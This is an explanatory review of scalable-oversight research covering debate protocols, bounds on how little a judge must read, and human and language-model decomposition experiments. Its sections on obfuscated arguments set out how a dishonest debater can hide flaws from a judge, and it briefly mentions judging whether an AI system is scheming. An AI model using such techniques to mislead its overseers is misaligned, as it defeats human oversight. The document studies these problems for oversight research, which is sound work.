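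| Alice's values for gates 1, 2 and 3 | Gate Bob names | What the judge finds |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 1 | The student passed both written exams, so gate 1 should be 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 3 | One of the inputs is 1, so gate 3 should be 1 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 3 | Alice's own final answer is 1 |

The same thing happens in a circuit of any size. If the right answer is 1 and Alice writes 0 for the last gate, her list contains a first wrong value, in the order the circuit computes them. Both inputs to that gate are correct, so the wrong value can't follow from them, and Bob can name the gate. If the right answer is 0, Alice can write the correct values, and Bob has no such gate to name.

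Picking out one of s gates takes log₂ s bits. The gate's value and its two inputs take three more, so the judge reads at most

log₂ s + 3 bits.

For a circuit with a million gates, this is about 23 bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues don't convert the figure into a number of distinct queries, but a million possible gates, each with eight combinations of three bits, make 8 million different views. That is well below the 10⁸ that Christiano considered probably safe. One person checking a view every 30 seconds would need about 33 working years for all of them. A circuit could have up to 12.5 million gates before the number of views passed 10⁸.

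The judge doesn't need the gate's number either. An ordinary program could follow Bob's pointer and show the judge only the gate's type, whether it is the last gate, and the three bits. With two types of gate, there would be 32 possible views for a circuit of any size, about as many as for the 15-state universal machine. As with that machine, the human judge would be applying a rule that a program could apply just as well.

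Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this method cross-examination, a name from research at OpenAI in late 2019 that Barnes, Christiano and colleagues reported in *Writeup*. *Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, describes its original form. Whenever a debater makes a statement, the organisers save a copy of that debater. The opponent can later question the copy, which doesn't know where the debate has gone since. This prevents a debater from making a vague claim and then adjusting the claim's meaning to suit whichever point is attacked. In the circuit version, Alice's list serves the same purpose, because she has to write all of it before Bob chooses a gate.

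A second method avoids the long list. The debaters start at the last gate and work backwards. At an AND gate that is supposed to be 0, Alice points to an input that is supposed to be 0. At an OR gate, Bob points to an input that is supposed to be 1. They end at a single bit of the circuit's input, and its value decides the debate, as one pixel did in Christiano's game about cats. The judge reads one bit for each layer of the circuit, plus the final input bit. In a circuit with a million gates in 1,000 layers, the judge could have to read 1,001 bits instead of 23. Even for very shallow circuits, this method saves at most about two bits.

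### The least a judge can read

Suppose the answer depends on every one of n input bits, as it does when the question is whether a file contains an odd number of 1s. A judge who reads ℓ bits chooses each location based only on the bits already read, so there is one possible first location, at most two possible second locations, at most four possible third locations, and so on. Over all possible debates, the judge can look in at most 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(ℓ−1) = 2^ℓ − 1 places. If some input bit is not among those places, the judge can't tell apart two inputs that differ only in that bit, even when they have different answers. So 2^ℓ − 1 must be at least n, which means ℓ must be greater than log₂ n.

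For a million-bit file, the judge must read at least 20 bits. A circuit for the odd-or-even question needs just under a million gates if it can use gates that test whether their two inputs differ, so 23 bits are enough for that question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that a judge who chooses at random what to read, and may be wrong a third of the time, still has to read at least log₂ n − 3 bits, or 17 for this file.

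It may be very hard to prove that any practical problem needs much more. A proof that a problem with easily checked solutions needs at least log₂ n + 6 bits, which is 26 for a million-bit input, would also prove that every circuit for that problem needs at least 8n gates. The best lower limit proved so far for an explicit problem of this kind is about 5n. Such limits are notoriously difficult to improve, so the lack of a proof is only weak evidence that no practical problem needs much more.

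### From small circuits to PSPACE

The most general result concerns PSPACE/poly, which extends PSPACE by letting the solver use notes prepared in advance. The notes can depend on the length of the input, n, but not on the input itself, and can be no longer than a fixed power of n. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that a problem is in this class exactly when a debate judge can decide it by reading a number of bits that grows no faster than log n.

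One half of the proof starts with an ordinary debate about a PSPACE problem. Its judge reads everything and then does a fairly long computation to pick a winner. Instead of having the judge do this, Alice writes out every step of the judge's computation and Bob points to a faulty step. A second judge checks only that step. (A third judge to check the second would not help, because each repetition adds three bits.)

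The other half turns the judge into a lookup table. For every sequence of bits the judge might have read so far, the table gives either the next place to look or the winner. A judge who reads 23 bits needs about 17 million entries. When the number of bits grows like log n, the table grows only as a fixed power of n, so it can serve as the notes. Saunders had used the same idea to replace a human overseer, but here the table needs no human to fill it in.

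Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that a million-bit input requires reading only about 20 bits, however complex the problem is. This is only a rough guide to how slowly the number grows, because their theorem allows any constant multiple of log n, and the constant depends on the problem. If the original judge's computation takes n² gates, or 10¹² for this input, the bound is 43 bits. The judge could then face 8 trillion possible views, 80,000 times Christiano's 10⁸, unless a program followed Bob's pointer and hid the gate's number.

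The first half of the proof also requires a judge whose computation Alice can write out, and no circuit diagram exists for a human judge. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when the judge is a language model or another system that the debaters can't read.

### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

The proofs assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that everyone knows the circuit. For a million gates, the first assumption hardly matters, because a laptop can compute every value and Bob only has to compare them with Alice's. But the judge could also use a laptop and skip the debate. Debate is more useful when the computation is too long to run in full, and then Bob may have no practical way to find the mistake. The pointer the judge reads is 20 bits long however much work Bob did to find the gate.

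The second assumption rules out many of the questions for which people want oversight. To check gate 417,203, the judge has to know what it does and which gates feed into it. Nobody has a circuit that decides whether a plan is good for the owner of a clinic. The debaters could use a neural network that predicts the owner's opinion, and the judge could then establish what the network answered, but that answer could still be wrong.

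Barnes and Christiano reported in 2020 that limited computing power had become a serious problem in debates between people. A dishonest debater could often produce what they call an obfuscated argument. Both debaters know that such an argument contains a mistake, but neither knows where it is.

They illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. Nobody has published its factors. The honest debater says that the number is not prime, and supports this with a fast test and a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater chooses a number X and makes two claims:

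- RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X.
- RSA-2048 has no prime factor above X.

At least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater can't say which. A debater who could always pick the right half could keep narrowing the range until only a factor was left. But the smaller factor lies among about 10³⁰⁸ numbers, so choosing halves at random would almost certainly fail. Each final question is small, since the judge only has to check whether one number divides RSA-2048, but that doesn't help if nobody can find the right question to ask.

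Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a good judge. The honest debater could explain that a mistake in the primality proof should be much easier to find than a factor, so failing to find a mistake is stronger evidence than failing to find a factor. Arguments about ordinary subjects can be harder to tell apart, and Barnes and Christiano constructed obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they were studying.

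They also give a general recipe. A debater defending an answer picks a related subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues that the subclaim is true and supports the answer, then repeats the process. If the answer is wrong and the subclaims are independent, the chance that ten of them are all true is about one in a thousand. The debater can therefore rely on false claims without knowing which ones are false.

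An honest argument may also be long and depend on every step. Any step the judge checks in it will be right, but so will almost any step in an obfuscated argument. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust a large argument in two situations: when a random search would find even a single flaw, or when the conclusion would be wrong only if the argument had many flaws. They believed that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments of either kind.

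### Giving the burden of proof to Alice

One response, used in a 2024 protocol called doubly-efficient debate, is to make the debaters write out their whole argument in a form that people can check. An honest debater can then win without much more computing power than the opponent. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a version of the computation that people can judge may be far too long to produce, even if the AI system's own version is short.

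In 2025, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* introduced prover-estimator debate, which keeps the recursive structure but changes the debaters' jobs. Alice, the prover, splits a claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that each one is true. Alice then chooses a subclaim whose probability she claims is too high or too low, and the debate continues there. At the last level, a human judges the subclaim. The rewards also depend on whether Bob's probabilities agree from one round to the next, and the rewards increase in later rounds so that an honest Alice can make up for earlier losses.

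Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Whichever subclaim Alice chooses is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only 10 percentage points and Alice's reward is small. If Alice hides the flaw again at the next level, the error falls to about one point. Alice therefore gains very little from knowing that Bob's estimates contain a problem if she can't locate it.

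This can also defeat an honest Alice. If a correct argument depends on all ten subclaims, slightly low probabilities for each can make the conclusion seem doubtful, and no single estimate is far enough off to earn Alice much. The protocol therefore guarantees a win for honesty only when the argument is stable, meaning that small changes to the subclaims' probabilities have little effect on the conclusion. It rejects unstable correct arguments along with incorrect ones, which makes it less useful but not less safe.

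The guarantee has other limits. The computing power that the proof allows Bob includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each split. This factor is about a billion for ten subclaims, so each split can have only a few subclaims. Bob is also only guaranteed to do well on average over many questions, and his strategy depends on Alice's. An early version of the main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the error and helped correct it.

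### How many flaws it takes to change the answer

The same three, with Jonah Brown-Cohen, also published a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) consider an AI agent that has written a social science paper. One of the paper's claims is that a statistical assumption is justified, and everyone agrees to accept this claim if most published papers on the subject are correct and support it.

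Say there are 90 papers, and Alice claims that 60 of them meet this condition. If the assumption is unjustified, at most 45 meet it, so at least 15 of Alice's 60 claims are false. Bob can pick one of the 60 at random and have at least a 1 in 4 chance of picking a false one, even if he doesn't know which ones are false.

Now suppose there are 99 papers and Alice claims that 50 support the assumption. A single false claim would change the result, and checking one of the 50 at random would find it only one time in 50. The protocol lets Bob object that the argument is too sensitive to individual mistakes, and Alice then loses without further debate, even if all 50 of her claims were right. Li and colleagues consider this rule reasonable because the individual judgements are fuzzy, and a conclusion that could change with any one of them deserves suspicion.

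Fractional block sensitivity, written ρ, measures this. Each subclaim gets a weight of zero or more, chosen so that any set of answers whose reversal would change the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The smallest possible total for all the subclaims is ρ. With 60 of 90 papers in favour, removing the majority takes 15 reversals. Giving each of the 60 a weight of 1/15 satisfies the condition, and the total is 4. With 50 of 99, one reversal removes the majority, so every supporting paper needs a weight of 1 and ρ is 50. An argument that needs all of its q subclaims to be true has a ρ of q.

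Bob picks each subclaim with probability proportional to its weight. If Alice's conclusion is false, correcting all the false answers would change it, so those answers have a total weight of at least 1 out of ρ. Bob therefore picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ.

The debate then repeats on the chosen subclaim. If a human judges the last subclaim after d levels, a single debate exposes a false claim with probability at least 1/ρ^d. For five levels with 90 subclaims at each split and a ρ of 4, that probability is one in 1,024, so about 3,000 debates would give a 95% chance of exposing the false claim. The full tree has 90⁵, or 5.9 billion, final subclaims.

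This protocol works for every individual question, not only on average, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. Alice must still be able to find a stable split of the claim and answer the subclaims correctly. Li and colleagues don't show how often real research questions allow this.

They also proved that no other protocol can do much better if it learns about human judgement only by asking for answers. When every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ, any method that is right with probability 1 − ε must ask at least (1 − 2ε)ρ^d questions. In the five-level example, a method that is right 95% of the time needs at least 922 questions. The bound holds even if the person checking can see the whole tree and has help from an honest Bob.

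### A few questions of any size

The figures for the last two protocols count how often the system consults a human, but they don't limit what the human sees. Both papers model human judgement as an oracle, a black box that takes a question of n bits and returns yes or no. Each consultation counts as one step, however long the question is. A 1,000-bit question is about 125 characters of ordinary computer text. There are about 10³⁰¹ possible questions of that length, and the system might ask any of them.

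The number of calls and the size of the query space can therefore be very different. Li and colleagues note that doubly-efficient debate could consult the human only once, if the debaters did work comparable to the whole tree. But that one question could come from a space of 10³⁰¹ possible questions. In the example about published papers, if the debate stops after one level, the human has to decide whether an entire paper is correct, which requires a high-bandwidth overseer.

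Someone also has to check that the splits are valid, meaning that correct answers to the subclaims give the correct answer to the claim. Li and colleagues use an agreed rule for this and require that people can easily verify it. For the 90 papers, verifying the rule means understanding how a majority of them would bear on the statistical assumption, which is more than any one final subclaim contains.

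The debaters could keep splitting until the final questions were small, but the number of debates would grow. If each split halved the question's length and had a ρ of 4, getting from 1,000 bits to fewer than 27 would take six more levels and about 4,096 times as many debates. The definitions also don't guarantee that splitting makes questions shorter, since each subclaim is formally a string of n bits, like the claim it came from.

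The lower bound also has limited force against small query spaces, because its proof requires all the final questions to be different. In the five-level example, that means 5.9 billion questions, 59 times Christiano's 10⁸. With a small query space, the same questions would recur, and one vetted answer could be reused each time. Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could read the "code" behind human judgement in general, but people could publish the whole table of answers for a small query space. Anyone could read that table as code, so human judgement would no longer be a black box.

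Brown-Cohen and colleagues list human judgement and debaters with limited computing power among their open problems, but their circuit argument extends easily to human judgement if the debaters can compute every value. Some gates can be questions for a person, each with w bits of input. If Bob names one of these gates, the judge reads the pointer, the w inputs and Alice's value, which total log₂ s + w + 1 bits. The person doesn't need the pointer to answer the question, so there are at most 2^w possible queries for each kind of question, however large the circuit is. With one kind of question and w = 26, the limit is about 67 million queries, few enough for people to check one at a time. But the proof assumes that the circuit already exists, so somebody first has to express the task as a circuit whose human questions are that small.

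## Experiments with people who see only part of a task

Experiments can help answer whether people can divide real work into questions that small. Ought ran several between 2018 and 2020, and researchers who study crowdsourcing and AI oversight have run related ones. Nearly all of these experiments let each person read far more than a query space of 27 to 100 bits allows. At 6.7 bits a word, the figure from Ren and colleagues' guessing experiment, ten minutes of reading at 200 words a minute comes to about 13,000 bits.

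These experiments test high-bandwidth decomposition, so they bear on small queries only indirectly. Because a person who sees a page can ignore most of it, a group that can't do a task when each member sees a page won't do it when each sees four words, unless it also gets many more calls. Success with a page each doesn't show that four words would be enough, since the group may have needed the page.

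### Ten minutes each on a programming problem

In the autumn of 2018, Ben Goldhaber, working with Ought, had volunteers write programs in relay. Each volunteer had ten minutes with a shared document of notes and a code editor before someone who had seen none of the earlier work took over. The problems came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that need some insight and a working program. One of the simpler ones is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers.

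Goldhaber and Evans (2020), in *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, report that 103 programmers started 40 problems, worked for 48 hours in total, and solved four. That averages 72 minutes a problem. Goldhaber and Evans estimate that one player working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes, so many chains stopped before a slow solo player would have finished. They did not rigorously compare the two methods, and conclude only that relay with inexperienced players is "probably" less efficient than solo work. Ought (2018) adds that some players could not have solved the problems alone either.

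The longest chain had 41 players and failed, probably because one faulty line of code remained at the end. No player could understand both the problem and the program well enough in ten minutes to find it. One player later described opening a ten-page document with no clear next step and spending the whole turn reading. The same player made the most progress when an earlier player had left a job that required no understanding of the larger problem, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

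Goldhaber said the experiment wasn't particularly informative about decomposition in general. The groups found the problems hard, but he couldn't tell whether the difficulty came from the problems, the teams or the software.

The relay players didn't have to split anything, but in a parallel series Ought enforced splitting with a web app called Mosaic. Participants saw one question at a time and could answer it or pass on subquestions. Seven to ten people from OpenAI, MIRI and similar organisations met for seven one-hour sessions and mostly worked on reading questions from the SAT, the American college admission test. They usually had 90 seconds per turn. A question that takes one person five to ten minutes took the group at least one to two hours, so they finished only a few. Ought was confident that the same people could learn to solve such questions reliably with more time and practice.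 It also concluded that the time pressure made the work needlessly hard, and that a character limit, perhaps 400 in and 400 out, would be better than a time limit.

### Judging an argument without reading the text

By 2019 Ought had switched from having people produce answers in pieces to having them judge answers in pieces, since checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) describes a set-up in which a judge must work out what a music critic thinks of an album but may read at most 650 characters. Two experts have read the whole review. One is honest, and the other tries to get a plausible wrong answer accepted. The judge can ask them up to six questions, and each question goes to a new judge, who chooses between the experts' two replies in the same way. The experts can't lie about what the review says or where it says it.

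Ought had not yet shown that this works reliably. One tree grew to 42 subquestions and 195 assignments for 22 people, and after more than two months its top-level question still had no answer. Ought then let the two experts agree on a single branch to follow, as in debate. It had also expected good strategies to emerge as people played, but they mostly didn't.

The experiment in Ought's *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020) was simpler, because the arguments were complete before any judge saw them. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a clearly true or clearly false claim about it. The expert then supported the claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with quotations. Another expert added quotations meant to undermine each step.

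Each judge saw one step and gave the probability that it held. A step from quotations to a subclaim came with up to 200 characters of quotations and 200 of rebuttal. The step from subclaims to the main claim could have 400 characters of subclaims and 200 of rebuttal. At least four people judged every step, and an argument passed only if all its steps passed. (This rule suits an argument with one visibly weak step, but it would do little against an obfuscated one.)

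Ought collected 2,722 judgments but doesn't say how many people gave them. For comparison, some judges saw only the bare claim, and others saw the claim with quotations but no subclaims:

| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim with quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| Single steps of the full argument | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

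Rejecting every claim would have scored 51%. The figures also overstate the method's performance, because Ought chose the rule for combining judgments after seeing the data, separately for each row. In the last row, a step passed unless roughly its most sceptical judge rated it below 23%. Ought also reports results for two other rules, which score 59% and 55% on the same judgments.

Ought concludes that judges who see one step can tell some valid arguments from invalid ones, but that the method is brittle because people disagreed so much about the same step. The results don't show that full arguments did better than quotations alone, so they aren't evidence that more splitting helped. Ought's staff wrote the arguments, and wrote claims that suited the format.

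The mistakes are more useful than the averages because several came directly from how little a judge could see. One false claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the activists "kids" and "brats", meaning immature adults. Anyone who read the whole review would know this, because it mentions, for instance, that one of them is a college graduate. But the evidence was scattered through the text, and it was hard to find a short quotation that would correct the first impression.

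Judges made similar mistakes with true claims. Under one of the rules, they rejected 12 of them, and Ought attributed six of these rejections to ambiguous or indirect evidence. A critic can make it clear over a whole paragraph that a film is good, for example, without saying so in any one sentence. Ought expected larger trees to help because they would leave room to discuss such nuances step by step. With four words per judge instead of 400 characters, far more of what a text conveys would be indirect in this sense, and the trees would have to make up for all of it.

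Missing evidence was another problem. For eight of the nine false claims that got through under that rule, judges failed to notice that part of the claim had no support in what they saw. The other expert couldn't point this out, because rebuttals had to be quotations and no quotation could show that evidence was missing. Ought proposed letting rebuttals include explanations, which would fix this but give the judge more text to read.

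Judges may disagree for reasons other than the length of the text. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that current oversight methods assume one person can give a clear and correct verdict on each subtask. Some subtasks will remain matters of judgement on which experts differ, such as how relevant a given experiment is to whether an AI system is scheming. The paper argues that splitting is still worthwhile if each piece is easier to judge than the whole. But the question about the experiment already fits on one line, and shortening it would not make it easier to judge.

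Ought planned to move on to deeper arguments and to claims about whole collections of books. In a comment on Owain Evans's *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (2020), Wei Dai said the results were not very conclusive and asked why he could find no later ones.

### When the pieces are obvious

People do well on very small pieces when somebody else has already found a good way to cut up the task. Cheng, Teevan and colleagues (2015), in *Break It Down*, gave 110 people one of three jobs, each in a whole version and a split version:

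- **Arithmetic**: add up the ten prices on a receipt, or see one line at a time and add its price to a running total.
- **Sorting**: put seven lines of ten numbers in order of how many odd numbers each contains, or compare two lines at a time.
- **Transcription**: write down 30 seconds of an audiobook, or do it in five clips.

Overall, the split versions took longer, by about 42 seconds for the receipt, but people made fewer errors in all three jobs. According to the fitted model, the chance of a wrong total fell from about 10% to 5%. On average, 77% of participants preferred the split versions. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the extra steps helped because people did less of the work in their heads, for example by typing in the running total instead of remembering it.

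The same person did all the pieces of a job, so they could remember the earlier ones, which a fresh copy of an overseer can't. All three jobs also divide naturally into smaller pieces, and Cheng and colleagues say that many complex tasks do not.

Programming is a harder case. In microtask programming, a developer gets a description of one function and its unfinished code, and adds or tests a single behaviour without knowing the rest of the project. Aghayi (2020), in *Large-Scale Microtask Programming*, describes a trial in which nine developers built most of a small to-do-list service. They completed 350 microtasks, in a median time of under five minutes each, and got 27 of 34 behaviours right. The developers still had to learn about the function they were working on, and *Crowdsourced Behavior-Driven Development* (2019), the full account of the trial, acknowledges that the necessary context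 "is not zero".

A controlled comparison followed. Aghayi and LaToza (2022), in *A controlled experiment on the impact of microtasking on programming*, had 14 developers work alone in the usual way for four hours, while another 14 did microtasks in crowds of seven. The crowd workers made their first contribution after 44 minutes on average instead of 164. A crowd of seven got through 5.76 times as much work as one ordinary developer, so each member was somewhat less productive. The quality of the code did not differ significantly. (Aghayi's earlier summary had reported gains in both quality and individual productivity.)

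The small loss of efficiency is encouraging, but the comparison leaves out the work of designing the functions, which someone who could see the whole task had to do beforehand. A low-bandwidth group would have to produce the design through small queries too.

### Letting an AI system do the splitting

In recent experiments on judging AI output, a language model splits the task into pieces. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on questions such as whether an AI agent's plan is unsafe. In one condition, Gemini stated the overall objective, split the question into subtasks and suggested answers to those it was confident about. The person could edit these answers, and also answered the remaining subtasks and reviewed the combined result.

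Majority-style votes by three people were right 64.5% of the time with this help and 62.5% without it. But on questions that Gemini got wrong by itself, the help lowered people's accuracy from 36.2% to 21.8%. In one set of detailed examples, people also caught fewer unsafe plans with the help (84.9%) than without it (89.7%). The comparisons were not randomised, so other differences between the conditions may have contributed.

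The most likely explanation has more to do with the suggested answers than with the splitting. In the set of questions about cultural knowledge, the model had already filled in 96% of the subtasks, and in most sessions it left none for the person. People mainly reviewed its work and tended to accept it. An overseer in an amplification scheme who opens replies from model copies may be in the same position.

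*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), an earlier study that used subtask delegation, reports errors that do come from splitting tasks. With delegation, every item that asked whether an AI assistant in a conversation was being deceptive was answered incorrectly. The model had split up the subject of the conversation, and no subtask covered whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously. In some logic puzzles, the model translated each character's statement into formal logic but never checked which statements could be true together.

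Better instructions for splitting the task might fix both problems. But the people answering the subtasks could at least see an overall objective to check them against, whereas someone who sees only "What is [1] about?" can't know that the real question is missing.

### How much each person saw

These designs differ greatly in how much they showed each person. The conversions below use Ren and colleagues' rate of 1.22 bits per character, so 27 to 100 bits is 22 to 82 characters. The sizes of the function, the sorting lines, the clip and the receipt are rough assumptions.

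| Task | What one person could see | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Programming relay | 2,000 words in ten minutes | 13,000 |
| SAT questions | 300 words in 90 seconds | 2,000 |
| Music reviews | 650 characters | 790 |
| Film-review arguments | 400 to 600 characters, plus a claim | 490 to 730, plus the claim |
| Microtask programming | A function of 17 lines, about 500 characters | 600 |
| Sorting | Two lines of ten two-digit numbers | 130 |
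| Transcription | The 15 or so words in a six-second clip | 100 |
| Receipt | A price below $100 and a total below $1,000 | 30 |

The last two are the most mechanical, and they fall within the range or close to it if we count only the words of the clip and the figures on the receipt. Sorting could easily do the same, since two lines would carry 20 bits if participants saw only whether each number was odd or even. The film reviews can't be reduced in this way. Even a simplified version of the step about the activists, with a claim and two supporting quotations, takes about 130 characters, or 160 bits.

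Ought's failures are weaker evidence against small queries than they might seem from the table, because the groups were so small. The film-review arguments averaged four steps each, and the whole relay experiment had 281 turns. A low-bandwidth group would make far more calls. At 30 seconds a call, finding the smallest of a million numbers digit by digit could take one person about 140 working years.

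People can take part in something that large only if a program stores their answers and reuses them. Ought tried this with Affable, the successor to Patchwork. Its programmer, Derek Elkins, used it to evaluate expressions in the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language in which everything is a function. He answered the questions that came up for two tiny expressions, and after that the program could evaluate any other expression without him, including those whose evaluation never finishes. He then checked the stored answers by reading them as code.

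In this case a person filled in a complete table for a small query space, but he was following a known procedure, as an overseer running a universal Turing machine would. Such a table would have saved Ought's film-review judges almost no work, because at 400 characters there are around 10¹⁴⁷ possible steps, and two different arguments would practically never contain the same one.

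## Experiments with language models that see only small pieces

Groups of language models can make millions of calls, far more than groups of people can, so they allow a much larger test of whether participants who each see only a small piece can complete a big task together. The oldest relevant experiment used an image classifier as its judge because language models in 2018 were too weak to debate.

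### Four pixels of a handwritten digit

Irving and colleagues tested debate on MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits in white on black. Two debating programs saw the whole image. One argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing pixels until the judge had seen four (or six, in a second version). They could reveal any pixel that wasn't black, but they couldn't lie about its value. The judge was a neural network trained beforehand to recognise digits from randomly chosen pixels. It saw only the revealed pixels, and the debater whose digit it rated more likely won.

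| Pixels shown | Judge's accuracy, random pixels | Honest wins, liar may switch digits | Honest wins, liar must commit to a digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

In the last column, the liar had to name a false digit before the first pixel was revealed and stick to it. Irving and colleagues tried all nine lies on every image, and the honest debater won only if every lie failed. Committing makes lying harder because the honest debater can pick pixels that count against that digit. In the second-to-last column, the judge chose among all ten digits, and the liar won if the judge chose any wrong one. This column is the fairer comparison with random pixels, and in it debate raised accuracy by 11.5 percentage points with four pixels and 15 with six.

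Most of the successful lies claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9. An honest debater could have disproved the claim of an 8 by showing a black pixel where an 8 would have ink, but the rules didn't allow black pixels. Ought's film-review judges had a similar problem, because no quotation could show them that evidence was missing.

If the judge sees four pixels, in any position and any shade, the number of possible views is up to 66 bits, and with six pixels it is up to 96 bits. Both are within the range Christiano was uncertain about, but far above the 27 bits (about 10⁸ views) he considered probably safe. Showing the judge three pixels without their shades, which the experiment didn't try, would allow about 80 million views, just under that threshold.

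Unlike an overseer running a universal Turing machine, this judge contributed knowledge of its own, because nobody had written down rules for telling a 4 from a 9. But it learned this from correctly labeled images, and people who need debate to settle a question don't have such labels. The debaters also had an unusual advantage, because they could consult the judge's network directly and simulated 10,000 continuations of the game before each move.

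Irving and colleagues also built a website where people could play a version of Christiano's one-pixel game about cats, and in informal games they found it extremely difficult to lie. They didn't think the one-pixel limit was a serious restriction, because an opponent could use a pixel to expose a false description of the rest of the picture. As in Christiano's version, the judge also heard the debaters' claims, and so received much more information than one pixel.

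### A million moves without a mistake

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, tested very small steps on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another with the help of a third. The player can move only one disk at a time and never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. In earlier tests, leading models asked to write out the whole solution in one go usually managed five or six disks and failed beyond that.

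Meyerson and colleagues' system, MAKER, makes a separate call to a language model for every move. The prompt contains the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. Judging by its published wording, it is roughly 500 tokens long. The strategy has two parts:

- If the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, move the smallest disk to the next peg, going round in a fixed direction.
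- If it did, make the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk where it is.

The model replies with a move and the resulting position, which goes into the next prompt. MAKER samples replies for each move until one is three votes ahead of every other. It throws away any reply that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format. With gpt-4.1-mini, a fairly small model that does no extended reasoning, it got every move right.

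At three votes a move, the run took at least 3.1 million calls. Even a short reply used 256 tokens, so the model must have generated at least about 800 million tokens. Meyerson and colleagues had tested several models on a sample of the moves and used the error rates to predict the cost of a full run. They predicted that gpt-4.1-mini would save thousands of dollars compared with the other commercial models. An open model, gpt-oss-20B, looked even cheaper, but its hosting service was less reliable.

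The paper doesn't count the distinct queries, but they are easy to count for this puzzle. Only the previous move and the position change from prompt to prompt. A perfect solution never repeats a position, so it produces 1,048,575 distinct queries, or 20 bits. At 30 seconds each, one person could check all the answers in a little over four working years. However, a single wrong move can take the system off this path, and there are 3²⁰ legal positions, about 3.5 billion. That is nearly 32 bits, before counting the different previous moves.

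Most of what the model reads does not affect the choice of move. The strategy depends on whether the smallest disk has just moved and which peg it is on. If it has just moved, the strategy also depends on which of the other two pegs has the smaller top disk. An ordinary program could keep track of the pegs and report only these facts, which would leave 3 + 6 = 9 possible queries for any even number of disks.

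With nine queries, the model would be doing no more than an overseer who applies Rule 110. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short program can solve the puzzle. They chose it to test whether models can reliably carry out a known plan, and they gave the model the plan, which is also the one models most often suggest when they aren't given one. The experiment therefore shows that a group can be extremely reliable once someone has found a good decomposition, but it doesn't test whether the group could find one.

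### Why a lead of a few votes is enough

Suppose a step has one right answer and one wrong answer, and each vote is independently right with probability p. Voting stops when one answer is k votes ahead.

Take any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins. If it contains w wrong votes, it must contain w + k right ones, so its probability is

p^(w+k) × (1 − p)^w.

Now turn every right vote into a wrong one and every wrong vote into a right one. In this mirror image the wrong answer wins, and its probability is

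p^w × (1 − p)^(w+k).

Dividing one by the other shows that the original sequence is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as its mirror image, whatever w is. Every winning sequence has exactly one mirror image, so the total chance of success is also (p/(1 − p))^k times the total chance of failure. The two chances add up to 1, which gives

chance that the step fails = 1 / (1 + (p/(1 − p))^k).

If p is 0.99, then p/(1 − p) is 99, and each extra vote of lead makes a failure about 99 times rarer:

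| Required lead, k | Chance that one step fails | Chance that a million steps all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | Practically none |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | Practically none |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 36% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

With a required lead of four votes, a step needs about 4.1 votes on average, because the first four usually agree. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a task 99 times as long needs one more vote of lead. Meyerson and colleagues found an error rate of around one in a thousand for replies of ordinary length. At that rate, a lead of three gives a 99.9% chance of getting through a million steps.

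The calculation also shows why each call should do very little. If one call had to make 1,000 moves and each had a 99% chance of being right, the whole reply would be right only about once in 23,000 attempts. Meyerson and colleagues' formula for the expected cost rises by about the same factor, because the system has to generate a huge number of long replies before enough of them match. This is a reason to use small steps, but not necessarily a small query space, since a model could read a whole book before making one move. However, Meyerson and colleagues add that models become less reliable as they have more text to read, so smaller views should also raise p.

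Voting also needs answers that can match. MAKER compares moves and positions exactly, which wouldn't work for translations, since two good translations rarely use the same words. Meyerson and colleagues suggest having a language model decide whether two answers mean the same thing. That would add a new kind of query, whose answers would also need checking.

### When most copies make the same mistake

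The formula assumes that copies make their mistakes independently and that each is more likely to be right than wrong. These assumptions nearly failed at step 10,241 of the million. The second peg held only disk 13. The third held eleven disks, which the prompt listed from bottom to top, beginning with 14 and ending with 2. The right move was to put disk 2 on disk 13. In some replies, the model read the list from the wrong end, took disk 14 to be on top, and moved disk 13 onto it.

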